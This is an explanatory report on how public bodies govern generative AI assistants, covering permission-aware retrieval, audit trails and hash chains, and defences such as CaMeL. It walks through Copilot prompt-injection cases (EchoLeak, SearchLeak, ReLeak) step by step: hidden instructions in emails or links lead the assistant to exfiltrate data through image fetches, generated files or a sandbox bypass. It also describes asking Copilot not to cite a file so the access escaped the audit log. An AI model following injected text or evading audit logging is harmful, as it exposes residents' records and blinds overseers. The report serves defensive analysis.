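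Massachusetts state employees may put personal data into generative AI tools, but they must first consult their agency's legal and security teams. The *Enterprise Use and Development of Generative Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2025), from the state's Executive Office of Technology Services and Security (EOTSS), sets this rule and says agencies should use as little personal data as the task allows. EOTSS also runs a sandbox where agencies build prototypes, and it allows no sensitive state data there. Jason Snyder, the technology secretary, told CommonWealth Beacon that agencies with regulated data would get their own closed workspaces, and that one for health records was still in development.

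Most of the state's promises to residents concern OpenAI. According to the Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Enterprise AI Assistant FAQs for State Employees*, the assistant runs in a "walled-off" environment, and OpenAI does not use prompts or outputs to improve its public models. Snyder adds that the contract obliges OpenAI to keep the data in Massachusetts, that employees cannot see each other's prompts, and that the state regularly checks whether these protections work. He also argues that a leak would embarrass OpenAI, but an auditor can't test that incentive.

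The FAQ also says that ChatGPT's memory feature may retain details from earlier conversations, such as a user's preferences or role. An office that handles individual cases should find out whether the feature could also store a claimant's details, because the memory is not part of the case file or subject to its retention rules.

State Representative Erika Uyterhoeven objects that the contract lacks clear privacy protections, according to The Shoestring's *Massachusetts’ AI program is more than meets the eye* (2026). The Shoestring, a local news outlet, also requested records on the state's wider use of AI. EOTSS had catalogued 40 uses and withheld all details of 31, along with the technical logs that could have supported its claims about data handling. The nine entries it released had fields for privacy impact assessments, but these were all blank, even though some of the tools process Social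 Security numbers or Medicaid data. Somebody may have done the assessments without recording them, but a spokesperson did not directly say whether anyone had.

One of those tools, for a Medicaid call centre, runs on servers owned by the consultancy Accenture, so promises about the ChatGPT workspace do not cover it. *State says resident data is safe with state AI tool* (Smith, 2026) reported in October, after recent AI hacking incidents, that officials stood by their assurances but advocates still had concerns.

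New York has published less about its assistant. *State AI Rollouts Are Outrunning Their Own Governance* (Sofi, 2026) notes that the state is extending the assistant, which is based on Google's Gemini, to more than 100,000 workers. The state's announcements link to no terms on where the data stays or what Google may do with prompts.

All these terms govern what the supplier does with the data, not which employee may read which record. When employees paste in text themselves, the office's existing systems control access, because a clerk can paste only what she can open. An assistant that searches the files itself needs its own access control.

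### Searching with the employee's permissions

Suppose the housing-benefit office lets its assistant search the council's whole file store. A clerk in the parking-permits team asks, "What do we have on 14 Mill Lane?" The store holds a parking application from that address and also a benefit claim with a doctor's letter. A well-designed search handles the question in four steps:

1. **Copy the permissions.** When the software builds the search index, it stores with every passage the list of groups that may open the original file. Passages from the doctor's letter carry the label "benefits caseworkers".
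2. **Identify the person.** The clerk has signed in with her work account, and the software looks up her current groups in the staff directory. It never takes her identity from the question, because anybody can type "I am a benefits manager".
3. **Filter.** The software drops every passage whose list has no group in common with hers.
4. **Rank.** It picks the most relevant of the remaining passages and sends only those to the model.

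The software needs to filter passages by permission before it picks the ten best. If it filtered afterwards, nine of the ten might come from the benefit claim and be removed, and the clerk would get an answer based on one passage even though the store held others she could read. Filtering the model's answer instead would be worse, because the doctor's letter would already be in the model's input and the model could paraphrase it in words that no filter recognises.

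Copied permissions can also go out of date. If a manager restricts a file at 9 a.m. and the index updates overnight, the file stays searchable all day. A careful design therefore rechecks permissions in the original file store for the few passages the search selects, before sending them to the model. A clerk's transfer to another team takes effect immediately, because the software looks up her groups each time she asks a question.

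All of these controls fail if the assistant answers questions through the same shared service account that builds the index. That account must be able to read every file, so the file store grants every request the assistant makes. The parking clerk can get the doctor's letter just by asking, with no hidden instruction. The file store's log records every request under the name "assistant", so it shows that "assistant" opened 6,000 files this week but not which employees asked for them.

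England's National Health Service (NHS) is rolling out Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office software. Constantin (2026), in *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff*, describes the rollout as the largest deployment of AI in healthcare. Staff can also build their own Copilot agents. According to NHS guidance, these agents search shared files with the user's own permissions, rather than those of a shared account, and exclude files labelled "Official Sensitive".

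### Files that were open all along

The filter repeats any mistakes in the permissions it copies. Copilot shows employees only what they already have permission to view, but many can view far more than anyone intended. John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, lists the usual causes: sites shared with the whole organisation, public links, and group access that nobody has reviewed in years. In the TikTok sketch, an employee asks Copilot for help with her goals and learns from a restructuring file that her job ends in February. Michael Bargury of Zenity told John that his company has seen many real cases of agents revealing information to the wrong employees. Zenity sells monitoring for AI agents, so it has an interest in saying this, but Microsoft also calls over-sharing one of the most common risks in a Copilot rollout.

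Until recently, the effort of searching kept these files private. If 2,000 folders are open to all staff and one contains a list of planned redundancies, an employee who spends 30 seconds on each needs about 17 hours to check them all. An assistant can find the list in seconds, even if the employee isn't looking for it.

The remedy is to review the permissions, which is slow, tedious work. In the meantime, an office can block Copilot from whole sites, or label sensitive files and block it from files with that label. Labelling depends on staff remembering to do it, and in the NHS that means around half a million people. NHS guidance tells them to always label sensitive files because Copilot can reach everything they have permission to view.

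Access control also depends on Microsoft's software. An organisation can set a data loss prevention policy that stops Copilot from processing items with a given label. On 21 January 2026, customers reported that Copilot Chat was summarising confidential emails despite such policies. Microsoft acknowledged the fault on 3 February in service advisory CW1226324, which Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes. It blamed a "code issue" affecting the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders appeared unaffected. Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February and expected to finish by the 24th.

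NHS England posted a notice about the fault on an IT support dashboard. Shrivastava (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Chat exposes confidential emails of users*, relays the BBC's report that, according to the NHS, only the people who wrote the emails could see them and no patient data got out. Microsoft also said that nobody gained access to anything they weren't already authorised to see. This is plausible, since both folders belong to the person asking. But the policy was meant to keep confidential text out of the AI system altogether, and for those two folders it failed for about two weeks at least.

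Office365ITPros checked the fix with a simple test that any public body could repeat every week. The tester sent an email labelled confidential about an invented "Project Bunny", then asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found a reference but could not disclose the content. That reply is harmless when the email is the user's own, but if the parking clerk got it about a neighbour's benefit claim, she would learn that the claim exists. A search that removes restricted files before passing results to the model prevents this, because the model receives no sign of the file.

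### Enforcing permissions inside the model

Security researchers disagree about whether ordinary software around the model is enough. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) distinguishes deterministic controls, such as a permission filter, from attempts to make the model itself more robust. *Chain-of-Authorization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that external controls are too rigid for systems with many users and changing permissions, and proposes training the model to respect authorisation.

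In their method, the software adds permission labels to the model's input. The system prompt would label the clerk "parking", and the doctor's letter would carry the label "benefits". Before answering, the model has to write out which labels the material requires, which labels the user holds, and whether to proceed. It should answer only if the user holds every required label. Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of users with the right labels, the wrong labels and no labels.

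The researchers tested three small models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on five sets of tasks and report a near-zero success rate for unauthorised requests. For authorised users, accuracy was lower than with ordinary fine-tuning in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and task, by between 0.3 and 10.3 percentage points. The researchers call the performance nearly identical to ordinary fine-tuning, which is fair for the tool-calling tasks but not for Mistral 7B on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, where accuracy dropped from 67% to 57%.

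Their argument is strongest for knowledge that the model learned in training. There is no file to check, so external software has to infer the required permission from the question. When the researchers added a separate classifier for this, accuracy on MMLU fell by 13 to 14 points, a bigger loss than with their own method. A public body can mostly avoid the problem by never training a model on restricted records.

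The argument is much weaker for retrieved documents, because the file store already holds the permissions, so nobody has to guess. Training a model only changes how likely it is to refuse. If one unauthorised request in 1,000 succeeded and staff made 5,000 such requests a month, most of them innocently, the office could expect five disclosures a month. The model also has to receive the doctor's letter before it can refuse to discuss it. The labels arrive in the same text stream as anything an attacker has written.

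Ordinary software also fails, as Microsoft's did, but engineers could trace that failure to a piece of code, correct it and rerun the test. Training probably makes most sense as a second layer behind the filter. Neither helps with over-shared files, because their labels are wrong.

### What the audit record should contain

Suppose the tenant whose hours were cut appeals six months later, saying the office miscalculated her benefit. To find out what happened, the office needs a record like this:

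| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Time and case | 3 March, 09:14, case 5521 |
| Person and role | staff number 14, benefits caseworker |
| Model and system prompt | exact version of each |
| Request | the tenant's letter and the caseworker's instruction |
| Documents retrieved | 2025 rate table; case file, pages 1–3 |
| Tool calls | change weekly hours from 30 to 16 |
| Output | the draft reply |
| Approver | staff number 27, approved at 09:31 |

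If the record contains last year's rate table, the search was at fault. If the table was right and the draft misquoted it, the model made the error and the approver missed it. The version numbers matter because the supplier may have replaced the model since March, so asking the same question again would prove little.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) uses an invented bank to show why audit trails are needed. A customer complains about a chatbot's mortgage advice months after receiving it, and the bank has to piece together from configuration files and email threads which version was live and who approved it. The paper proposes a single log for technical events and human decisions. When a manager approves a new version or waives a safeguard, the log records who decided, why and with what limits. The approver's name proves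 only that somebody clicked the button, so a later section covers how carefully people review what they approve.

Copilot's own log covers much of the table. According to Microsoft, it records the user, the time, the files Copilot accessed and their sensitivity labels, and the model's name and version. Messages appear as identification numbers, so an investigator has to find the text elsewhere. The common fields do not include an approver.

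### Making tampering visible

A log is weak evidence if the person under investigation can edit it. A hash chain makes edits detectable by giving each entry a code computed from its content and the previous entry's code.

In a toy version, each entry contains just the approver's staff number. To get its code, multiply the previous code by 3, add the staff number and keep the last two digits. With a starting value of 10, the first code is 3 × 10 + 14 = 44. The second is 3 × 44 + 27 = 159, which becomes 59. Now suppose somebody changes the second approver from 27 to 28 to shift the blame to a colleague:

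| Entry | Staff number | Original code | Code after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 44 | 44 |
| 2 | 27, changed to 28 | 59 | 60 |
| 3 | 35 | 12 | 15 |

An auditor who recalculates the chain gets 60 for the second entry, where the log has 59. If the forger also changes that code to 60, the third entry's code no longer matches, so the forger has to rewrite every code to the end of the log.

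With only 100 possible codes, a forger could easily find a false entry that gives the right code. Real systems use a function such as SHA-256, which has about 10^77 possible codes, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second entry with the same code. Ojewale and colleagues use SHA-256 in a small open-source program that recalculates the chain and reports the first mismatch.

Someone with full control of the log could still rewrite the whole chain, or delete the last few entries and leave a shorter chain that still passes the check. The office therefore needs to send the latest code regularly to someone outside its control, such as an external auditor. If the auditor recorded 12 for the last entry and the log now shows 15 for that entry, the log has been altered. Ojewale and colleagues suggest digital signatures and outside timestamping services for the same reason.

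### Entries that Copilot never wrote

A hash chain can't reveal a missing entry if the software never wrote it. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without recording the file in the audit log. He could cause this by asking Copilot not to link to the file. An employee about to leave for a competitor could have used this method to read confidential documents without the audit log recording it. Korman points out in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* that it could also happen by accident, since he had only been trying to generate log entries for a product test.

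Korman reported the flaw to Microsoft, which told him a full fix would arrive on 17 August. Microsoft rated the flaw "important" but gave it no CVE number (an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws) and told him it had no plans to inform customers. So there is no official notice of how many logs have gaps or for how long. Korman thinks any organisation that used Copilot before 18 August may have an incomplete log, but he names no affected public body. Bargury had disclosed the same problem a year earlier, so the gap probably lasted at least that long.

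Office365ITPros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes a test after the fix in which the log listed the files for the same kind of request. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports similar gaps in Microsoft's tool for building agents. From at least 29 August to 25 September 2025, the tool did not log four types of administrative event, including changes to sharing and authentication. Microsoft had fixed this by 5 October, but in March 2026 two of the four types were again missing from some logs.

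A public body should test its audit log as it would test any other control. A tester opens a known file through the assistant, tells the assistant not to mention the file, and checks whether the log recorded the access. It is safest for the search software to write the log entry when it fetches the text, so that the record does not depend on the wording of the request or the answer.

### How much to keep

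A complete audit trail is also a new collection of personal data. If the housing office logs every prompt and output, it makes a second copy of information about its tenants' incomes and illnesses, which anyone with access to the log can read. Keeping a full record therefore conflicts with data minimisation, the principle of keeping no more personal data than a task needs.

Ojewale and colleagues recommend logging metadata rather than raw text, with pointers to fuller records under stricter access controls. If the chained log holds only a hash of each text, the office can delete the text when its retention period ends and still verify the chain. However, hashing does not make data anonymous. An ordinary computer can hash every possible Social Security number, at most a billion, in minutes and find the one that matches, so the office should include a secret key when computing each hash.

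The Commonwealth of Massachusetts says it logs basic activity but reviews the logs only through legal or administrative processes, and Snyder says managers cannot access their employees' prompts. This protects staff from surveillance. On a strict reading, it also means nobody would notice a clerk looking up her neighbours unless somebody had already complained. Automatic alerts for unusual patterns would be a reasonable compromise.

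EOTSS warns employees that AI-generated content may fall under the state's public-records law, so they should not assume that their conversations are private. Detailed logs can also widen a lawsuit. Office365ITPros relays a warning from the law firm Redgrave that once a log shows Copilot opened a file, the other side can demand that file, even if Copilot opened it only briefly during a search. Logs can also become the subject of a dispute. When The Shoestring appealed against the state's refusal to release its AI records, the supervisor of public records ordered EOTSS to hand them over for private review.

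Since December 2025, the state's food-benefits department has been testing a tool that transcribes calls about benefits and drafts a summary, which a caseworker edits and saves to the caller's record. The department keeps the summary and discards the transcript, which limits what could leak and what the federal government could obtain. The Trump administration has demanded personal data on food-benefit recipients under an order that covers data "generated by" state programmes, although a federal judge had twice blocked the demands by February 2026.

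But if a caller says she earns $1,090 a month and the summary records $1,900, there is no transcript to prove her right. Recipients have 90 days to request a hearing, so the department could delete each transcript after 90 days, or at the end of the case if somebody appeals. It would then always hold about three months of calls, including whatever callers said about their health and immigration status.

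## Hidden instructions and unsafe output: the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaws of 2025 and 2026

Permission filters stop employees from opening files they aren't authorised to see, but they don't prevent an outsider from getting an authorised employee's assistant to read a file and send its contents outside the institution. Between June 2025 and December 2026, security researchers showed three times that this was possible with Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant that NHS England is rolling out to its staff. Microsoft has fixed all three flaws, which the researchers named EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak. Neither Microsoft nor the researchers know of anyone who used them to steal data.

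### EchoLeak: an email that nobody had to open

Aim Security reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025 and published it that June. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025) describes it as an attack that needed one email and no account inside the organisation. Researchers call the flaw "zero-click" because the recipient didn't have to open the email or click on anything. The recipient did have to use Copilot, though. When they asked it an ordinary question, Copilot searched their mailbox and files for relevant passages and could pick up the outsider's email along with their own documents.

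From there the theft followed the route described earlier for the housing office, with the private data leaving in the address of an image.

Microsoft had put four safeguards in the way, and all of them failed. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, goes through them in order:

1. A filter that should stop injected instructions before they reach the model let the email through.
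2. Code that removes outside links from Copilot's answers failed to recognise some of them.
3. A content security policy, which tells the browser the sites from which a page may load images, blocked the attacker's server but allowed Microsoft Teams. A Teams service would fetch an outside address for anyone who asked.
4. Copilot normally cites the emails it has used, but Aim's researchers could keep it from citing theirs.

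Filtering was the hardest task. Ravia points out that instructions to a model can look just like instructions to the person reading the email, and that there are few good collections of real attacks for training a filter. Most work emails ask somebody to do something, so a much stricter filter would probably also block many legitimate ones.

The attacker could get anything in the text the model was working from, including the chat history, the emails and files Copilot had just retrieved, and the names of the user and the organisation. A stolen password would expose more, but if the user were a caseworker, this text could easily include a tenant's medical letter.

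Ravia calls the underlying fault an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from an untrusted source causes the model to use data that the text's author has no right to. This is close to the confused deputy from the first section. Ravia defends the new term by arguing that engineers need precise names for types of flaw before they can build precise defences, which Aim also sold.

Microsoft took nearly five months to repair EchoLeak. Kundu reports in *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent* that the company had a fix ready by April but found further flaws in May, and that its first attempts to block the attack's routes in each app didn't work. Microsoft applied the final repair on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives the severity as 9.3 out of 10 on CVSS, the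 standard scale for software flaws, and reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited EchoLeak.

### SearchLeak: one click on a Microsoft link

A year later the security company Varonis published a second route, SearchLeak, in which the hostile text arrived in a web link. A link to Copilot's enterprise search can contain a query, and Copilot ran the query as soon as the page opened and followed any instructions in it. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026), an alert from Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, warned that phishing filters might miss the link because it led to a genuine Microsoft address.

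Better models may not close this entry point, because Copilot received the text where it normally receives the employee's own question. Even a model that never followed instructions in documents could have followed this one. An obvious remedy is ordinary web engineering, in which the page shows the query and submits it only after the employee presses a button.

The second fault was that Microsoft's software converted risky code in Copilot's answers into harmless text only once the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer piece by piece, so it had already requested the image by the time the clean-up ran. GOV.UK Chat checks each answer before showing it, which is slower but prevents this fault.

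The third fault was in Bing. Copilot's page allowed images from Bing, which had an image-analysis function that fetched a picture from any address it received. The browser contacted only Bing, as the policy permitted, and Bing then contacted the attacker's server. This type of flaw, called server-side request forgery, is much older than language models. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) stresses that the attack needed all three faults, so fixing any one would have stopped it.

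An attacker could have reached anything the employee could open, including emails, calendar entries, and indexed SharePoint and OneDrive files. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* singles out one-time login codes and password-reset links because they stay valid for several minutes and could give access to other accounts.

Dolev Taler of Varonis had already used the same kind of link against the consumer version of Copilot. Microsoft received a report of that flaw, called Reprompt, in August 2025 and patched it in January 2026. Varonis was surprised that the technique also worked on the enterprise version, which is supposed to have stronger safeguards. Microsoft had apparently fixed the consumer version without removing the same weakness from the enterprise version.

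Microsoft fixed SearchLeak on its servers and found no evidence of malicious use. It rated the flaw "critical", but the CVSS score was 6.5, or "medium", because the victim had to click. An office that chooses which flaws to investigate by score alone could have overlooked it.

### ReLeak: three more ways out

Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025, and the team that had found EchoLeak resumed its research on Copilot. Simonovich (2026) published the results in *ReLeak* on 3 December 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the researchers used AI agents to write and test malicious emails. The attacks got past Microsoft's filter and required no click. The researchers found three separate ways to extract the data.

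The first again used an image address that Bing fetched. In the second, Copilot created a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a link, and Microsoft's background software followed the link while processing the file. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* adds that the request could go out after the chat had ended, so closing the Copilot window would not have stopped it.

The third route went through the code interpreter, a closed environment ("sandbox") where Copilot runs programs it has written, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. According to Microsoft's documentation, the sandbox blocked outgoing network traffic, but the researchers got around the block and sent data straight to an outside server. This flaw scored 8.6.

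As with SearchLeak, the data at risk was everything the victim's permissions let Copilot retrieve. Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, and Microsoft patched the last of them on 15 November. Cato says it knows of no affected customers.

| Flaw | Hostile text arrived in | Data left through | Microsoft's repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | an email | an image fetched by Teams | by June 2025 |
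| SearchLeak | a link to Copilot's search | an image fetched by Bing | by June 2026 |
| ReLeak, images | an email | an image fetched by Bing | 15 November 2026 |
| ReLeak, files | an email | a link in a generated file | 11 November 2026 |
| ReLeak, code | an email | the code sandbox | 17 September 2026 |

### Handling output as if a stranger had typed it

Each of these thefts needed two faults. The model followed text that an outsider had written, and other software then acted on the model's output. With only the first fault, the caseworker would have seen an odd or misleading answer, but the case file would not have left the institution. The second fault does damage only if somebody can steer the output.

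Nobody has a complete fix for the first fault, for reasons the next section covers. The second is insecure output handling, which engineers have dealt with for decades. In *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) match it to long-standing entries in the public catalogue of software weaknesses, such as failing to encode output properly. They argue that language models act as a channel through which old web flaws return. The general rule is to treat a model's output like text a stranger has typed into a form. How to do this depends on where the output goes.

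If the model's output is going to a web page, the software should encode it. A browser treats the character "<" as the start of a command, such as one to load an image. Encoding replaces that character with a code that makes the browser display it instead. Varonis draws the lesson from SearchLeak that this has to happen before the browser receives the text. Encoding need not delay the answer, because software can encode each fragment as it arrives. A check on the meaning or tone of the whole answer, like GOV.UK Chat's, has to wait until the answer is complete.

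Databases need a different control. Suppose the housing assistant looks up claims by surname, and the software inserts the name between single quotation marks in a database command. If the name is O'Brien, the database treats the apostrophe as the closing quotation mark and "Brien" as part of the command. An attacker can exploit the same error to insert their own command. A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command with a placeholder and the name separately, so the database never treats the name as an instruction.

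That only works if a programmer wrote the command. Some assistants let the model write the entire query, which leaves no trusted part to protect. The office should then connect the assistant through a read-only account limited to the records the caseworker may see. It is usually better to give the model a short list of prepared queries and let it fill in the values.

A fixed format helps if the output is short and predictable. When the assistant records the tenant's new working hours, the software can accept only a whole number from 0 to 168, the number of hours in a week. This blocks a web address or a paragraph from a neighbour's file, but a false number can still get through, so the approval gate is still needed. A fixed format is not much use for a drafted letter, which has to be free text.

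Software can check the address of each link and image against a list of permitted destinations. Copilot's image policy was such a list, but it approved whole sites. One of these was Bing, which includes a function that contacts any address, so approving Bing in effect approved every address. A narrower list would name exact pages or folders. Better still, the model could return only the number of the source it used and the software could look up the address, so the model would have no address in which to hide anything.

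Code that a model has written should run in isolation, with no network connection, no passwords and no files beyond those the task needs. ReLeak's third route shows that this isolation also needs testing. Cato's researchers had to look for ways around the block on internet access from Copilot's sandbox, so a simple attempt to connect might well have failed and falsely reassured the tester.

### Why closing one outlet was not enough

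The image policy restricts only the browser. A server at Bing, a program that processes new files, and a sandbox could each send requests that the policy does not cover. Even if Microsoft had perfected the browser's rules after EchoLeak, two of ReLeak's three routes would have remained open.

Even the browser's rules were hard to get right. Ravia's account of EchoLeak included the policy, which had about 30 entries, most of them Microsoft services. One was Bing, so the outlet that Varonis used in 2026 had been on a published list for a year. To make the list safe, Microsoft would have had to check every listed site for functions that fetch outside addresses, and check again whenever a team added a feature, while an attacker needs to find only one such function. Bing was used again in ReLeak, so either the SearchLeak repair left some path through Bing open or a later change created one.

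In a note on *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the three conditions that together make such thefts possible: access to private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out. He had already seen the same kind of attack in a dozen products. Removing any one of the three conditions would stop it. An office assistant has to read private files, and it is much less useful if it can't read incoming email, so suppliers concentrate on blocking the way out. But new features, such as Copilot's generated files and code sandbox, keep adding ways out.

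### Patched, but for how long?

In Microsoft's defence, it repaired every flaw, customers had to do nothing, and there is no known victim. Repairs also got faster, from nearly five months for EchoLeak to between about four and sixteen weeks for the ReLeak flaws. A public body running its own assistant would probably not have done better, and might never have learned that it had a problem.

The lack of known victims is only limited evidence that there were none, because these attacks leave few traces that a customer could find. In EchoLeak, the researchers kept Copilot from citing the malicious email, and a gap in Copilot's audit log, which Microsoft closed in August 2025, might have kept the email out of the customer's records too. Microsoft's statements deserve some weight because it can search server records that its customers never see, but customers cannot check those statements.

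The researchers say the cause remains. Cato's team, quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, complained of "too little progress" since EchoLeak. Cato and Varonis both sell security products and benefit from alarm, but their claim implied that more flaws would follow, and that has happened twice. After EchoLeak, Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss said that a lasting solution would require fundamentally redesigning how agents work, according to Kundu. Microsoft patched the routes, and the same team found three new ones within 18 months.

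For a public body deciding whether to rely on the product, the researchers have the stronger argument. Microsoft knew of at least one unrepaired route for about eight of the 22 months from January 2025 to mid-November 2026, not counting the time it took to repair SearchLeak. Cato's use of AI agents also suggests that new routes are becoming easier to find, for criminals and foreign intelligence services as well as for researchers. A public body could reasonably assume that some such route is open at any given time.

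### What a public customer can check

The office cannot inspect or repair Copilot's code, and Ravia believes that no setting available to administrators would have prevented EchoLeak. Official notices offer little help. In May 2026, the Spanish cybersecurity institute used one sentence to describe another Copilot flaw as one that could let an attacker obtain information over a network (INCIBE, *CVE-2026-26129*, 2026). When Cato published ReLeak, the public catalogue had details of only one of the three flaws.

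The office does control how much Copilot can reach. All of these attacks worked within the victim's permissions, so an employee who can open 300 case files exposes far less than one who can open 30,000. The Next Web reports that Varonis recommends tighter permissions and less indexed content to limit the damage from any future flaw. In People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees*, Michael Bargury of Zenity compares keeping sensitive data away from agents to Whac-a-Mole and would put more effort into detecting misuse and reacting quickly. Detection is worth having, but permissions should come first because in these attacks the data leaves within moments, and a tenant's medical history can't be reset like a password.

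Monitoring also covers only some of the attack routes. Varonis advises security teams to look for Copilot search links that contain web code or instructions, and The Next Web also recommends looking for unusual requests to Bing's image service. An office can monitor both because the clicks and the browser's requests start on its own computers. In the other two ReLeak routes, the request went from Microsoft's servers to the attacker's without crossing the office's network.

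The office can test the system from outside. It can hire specialists, with the supplier's permission, to attack an account containing invented case files, and watch whether any of the invented details reach a server that the testers own. It should repeat the test after major new features, because such features created two of the ReLeak routes. A clean result shows only that those testers found nothing in the time they had.

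The rest has to go into the contract. A public body could require the supplier to report, within a fixed number of days, any flaw that exposed the body's data, and to state when the exposure began and ended. It could also require the supplier to search its server records for signs of an attack on that body and share the results, including what the records could not have shown. A large buyer such as the NHS has a better chance of getting these terms than a district council, but the council can still keep its child-protection files out of Copilot's reach.

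## Limiting what a deceived model can do: the CaMeL design and its alternatives

Microsoft's repairs to Copilot blocked ways of sending stolen data out, but they didn't stop the model from following instructions in a stranger's text. In December 2025 the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued that nobody may ever be able to stop this completely. If so, a public body has to assume that attackers will sometimes deceive the model, and limit what it can do when they succeed.

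### The missing boundary between instructions and data

The argument starts from SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form. The technique is nearly 30 years old, and attacks peaked around 2010. They are now rare because programmers can prevent them with parameterised queries, which keep commands and data apart, as in the earlier example of a claimant named O'Brien.

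In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C explains why language models have no equivalent. A model only predicts the next token in a stream that mixes the office's instructions with the tenant's letter. Developers can label part of the stream as data and train the model to treat it that way, but this adds a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't have.

David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy by making the program check whose authority a request rests on, but this doesn't work for a language model, so they have to make attacks less likely and less damaging. To plan for that damage, the office should ask what an attacker could do with direct access to every tool the model can use. If the answer is unacceptable even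 with the office's safeguards in place, a language model may be the wrong choice for the job.

This reasoning is convincing as an argument that training can't guarantee protection, but it is weaker evidence about how often attacks will succeed. A system that only predicts the next token can still learn that a letter is rarely a source of orders, much as a new clerk learns not to pay everyone who writes "pay me immediately". David C leaves room for this, writing only that it is "very possible" that nobody will ever fully prevent the attacks. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether training can make successful attacks rare enough.

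### How far training has reduced the risk

Anthropic tests its Claude models for prompt injection and publishes the results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. The July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), puts the chance of a successful attack at 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. The figures for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, were 0.5% and 5.5%. The lowest 15-attempt figure for another company's model was 16.5%, for Muse Spark.

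Progress has been quick. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported in November 2025 that attackers beat Opus 4.5 on 4.7% of single attempts and 63% of the time within 100 attempts. That was a different test, however, from the same security company, Gray Swan. Eight months later The Decoder ran the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, because no attack had succeeded in 129 scenarios in which the model operated a web browser with Anthropic's own software around it.

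A housing office could reasonably argue from these numbers that training is enough. If ten people a year each hid an instruction in a letter once, a 0.2% success rate would mean about one success every 50 years. Forged letters and mistakes by tired clerks surely cause wrong payments more often than that.

However, anyone can buy access to the same model, try 1,000 wordings at home and send the office only the one that works best. The attacker won't know the office's system prompt, so some of these letters will fail, but the office can't assume that each has only a 0.2% chance of succeeding. A wording that works could also work against every other council that uses the same assistant.

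Test results also vary widely with the attacks testers choose. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues made 949 attacks on GPT-5.5, and none succeeded. On the benchmark in Anthropic's card, attackers succeeded against the same model within 15 attempts 20.8% of the time. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that every frontier model failed at least sometimes in a large competition where people adapted their attacks to the defences.

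A buyer can't easily compare suppliers either. In mid-2026, VentureBeat compared the developers' safety documents. Anthropic had tested four kinds of use and reported results for repeated attempts. OpenAI had published a single score for one kind of use, based on known attacks, and Google had published no prompt-injection test. OpenAI has said that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

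Training a model to resist attack is worthwhile, and an office should choose a model that does this well. But a low rate of successful attacks is a poor reason to let the model move money when ordinary software can make some of the worst outcomes impossible.

### How CaMeL handles a hostile letter

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published the best-known design of this kind, CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), in 2025. It builds on Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to use two models and let only one of them read untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how the parts fit together.

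In the example of the tenant whose employer cut her hours from 30 to 16, the man who typed her letter has added an instruction to the assistant in white text. It says to change the bank account that receives her benefit payments to his own. The caseworker, who can't see the instruction, asks the assistant to record the new hours in case 5521 and draft a reply.

The request goes to a privileged model, which knows what functions are available but never sees the letter. It writes a plan in the form of a short program, roughly like this:

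```
letter = read_letter(case=5521)
hours  = ask_reader("New weekly hours?", letter, whole_number)
rules  = search_rules("reduced working hours")
reply  = ask_reader("Draft a reply using these rules", letter, rules)
update_hours(case=5521, hours)
show_draft(reply)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, then carries out the plan:

1. It fetches the letter and attaches a tag that records where the text came from and who may read it.
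2. It passes the letter to a quarantined model, here named `ask_reader`, which has no tools. This model reads everything, including the hidden line, and has to return a whole number.
3. It stores the answer, 16, with a tag showing that the number came from the letter. The draft reply gets a similar tag. The privileged model can refer to these values by name but never sees them.
4. Before each function call, it runs the office's policies. A policy is a small program that looks at the function, the values and their tags, and either allows the call or denies it. One might say that a figure from a letter can enter the case record only after a caseworker has approved it.

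The bank account doesn't change, because the plan contains no call that changes a bank account and the quarantined model, which read the hidden line, can't add one. This holds even if that model is completely deceived, so the protection doesn't depend on how well the model was trained.

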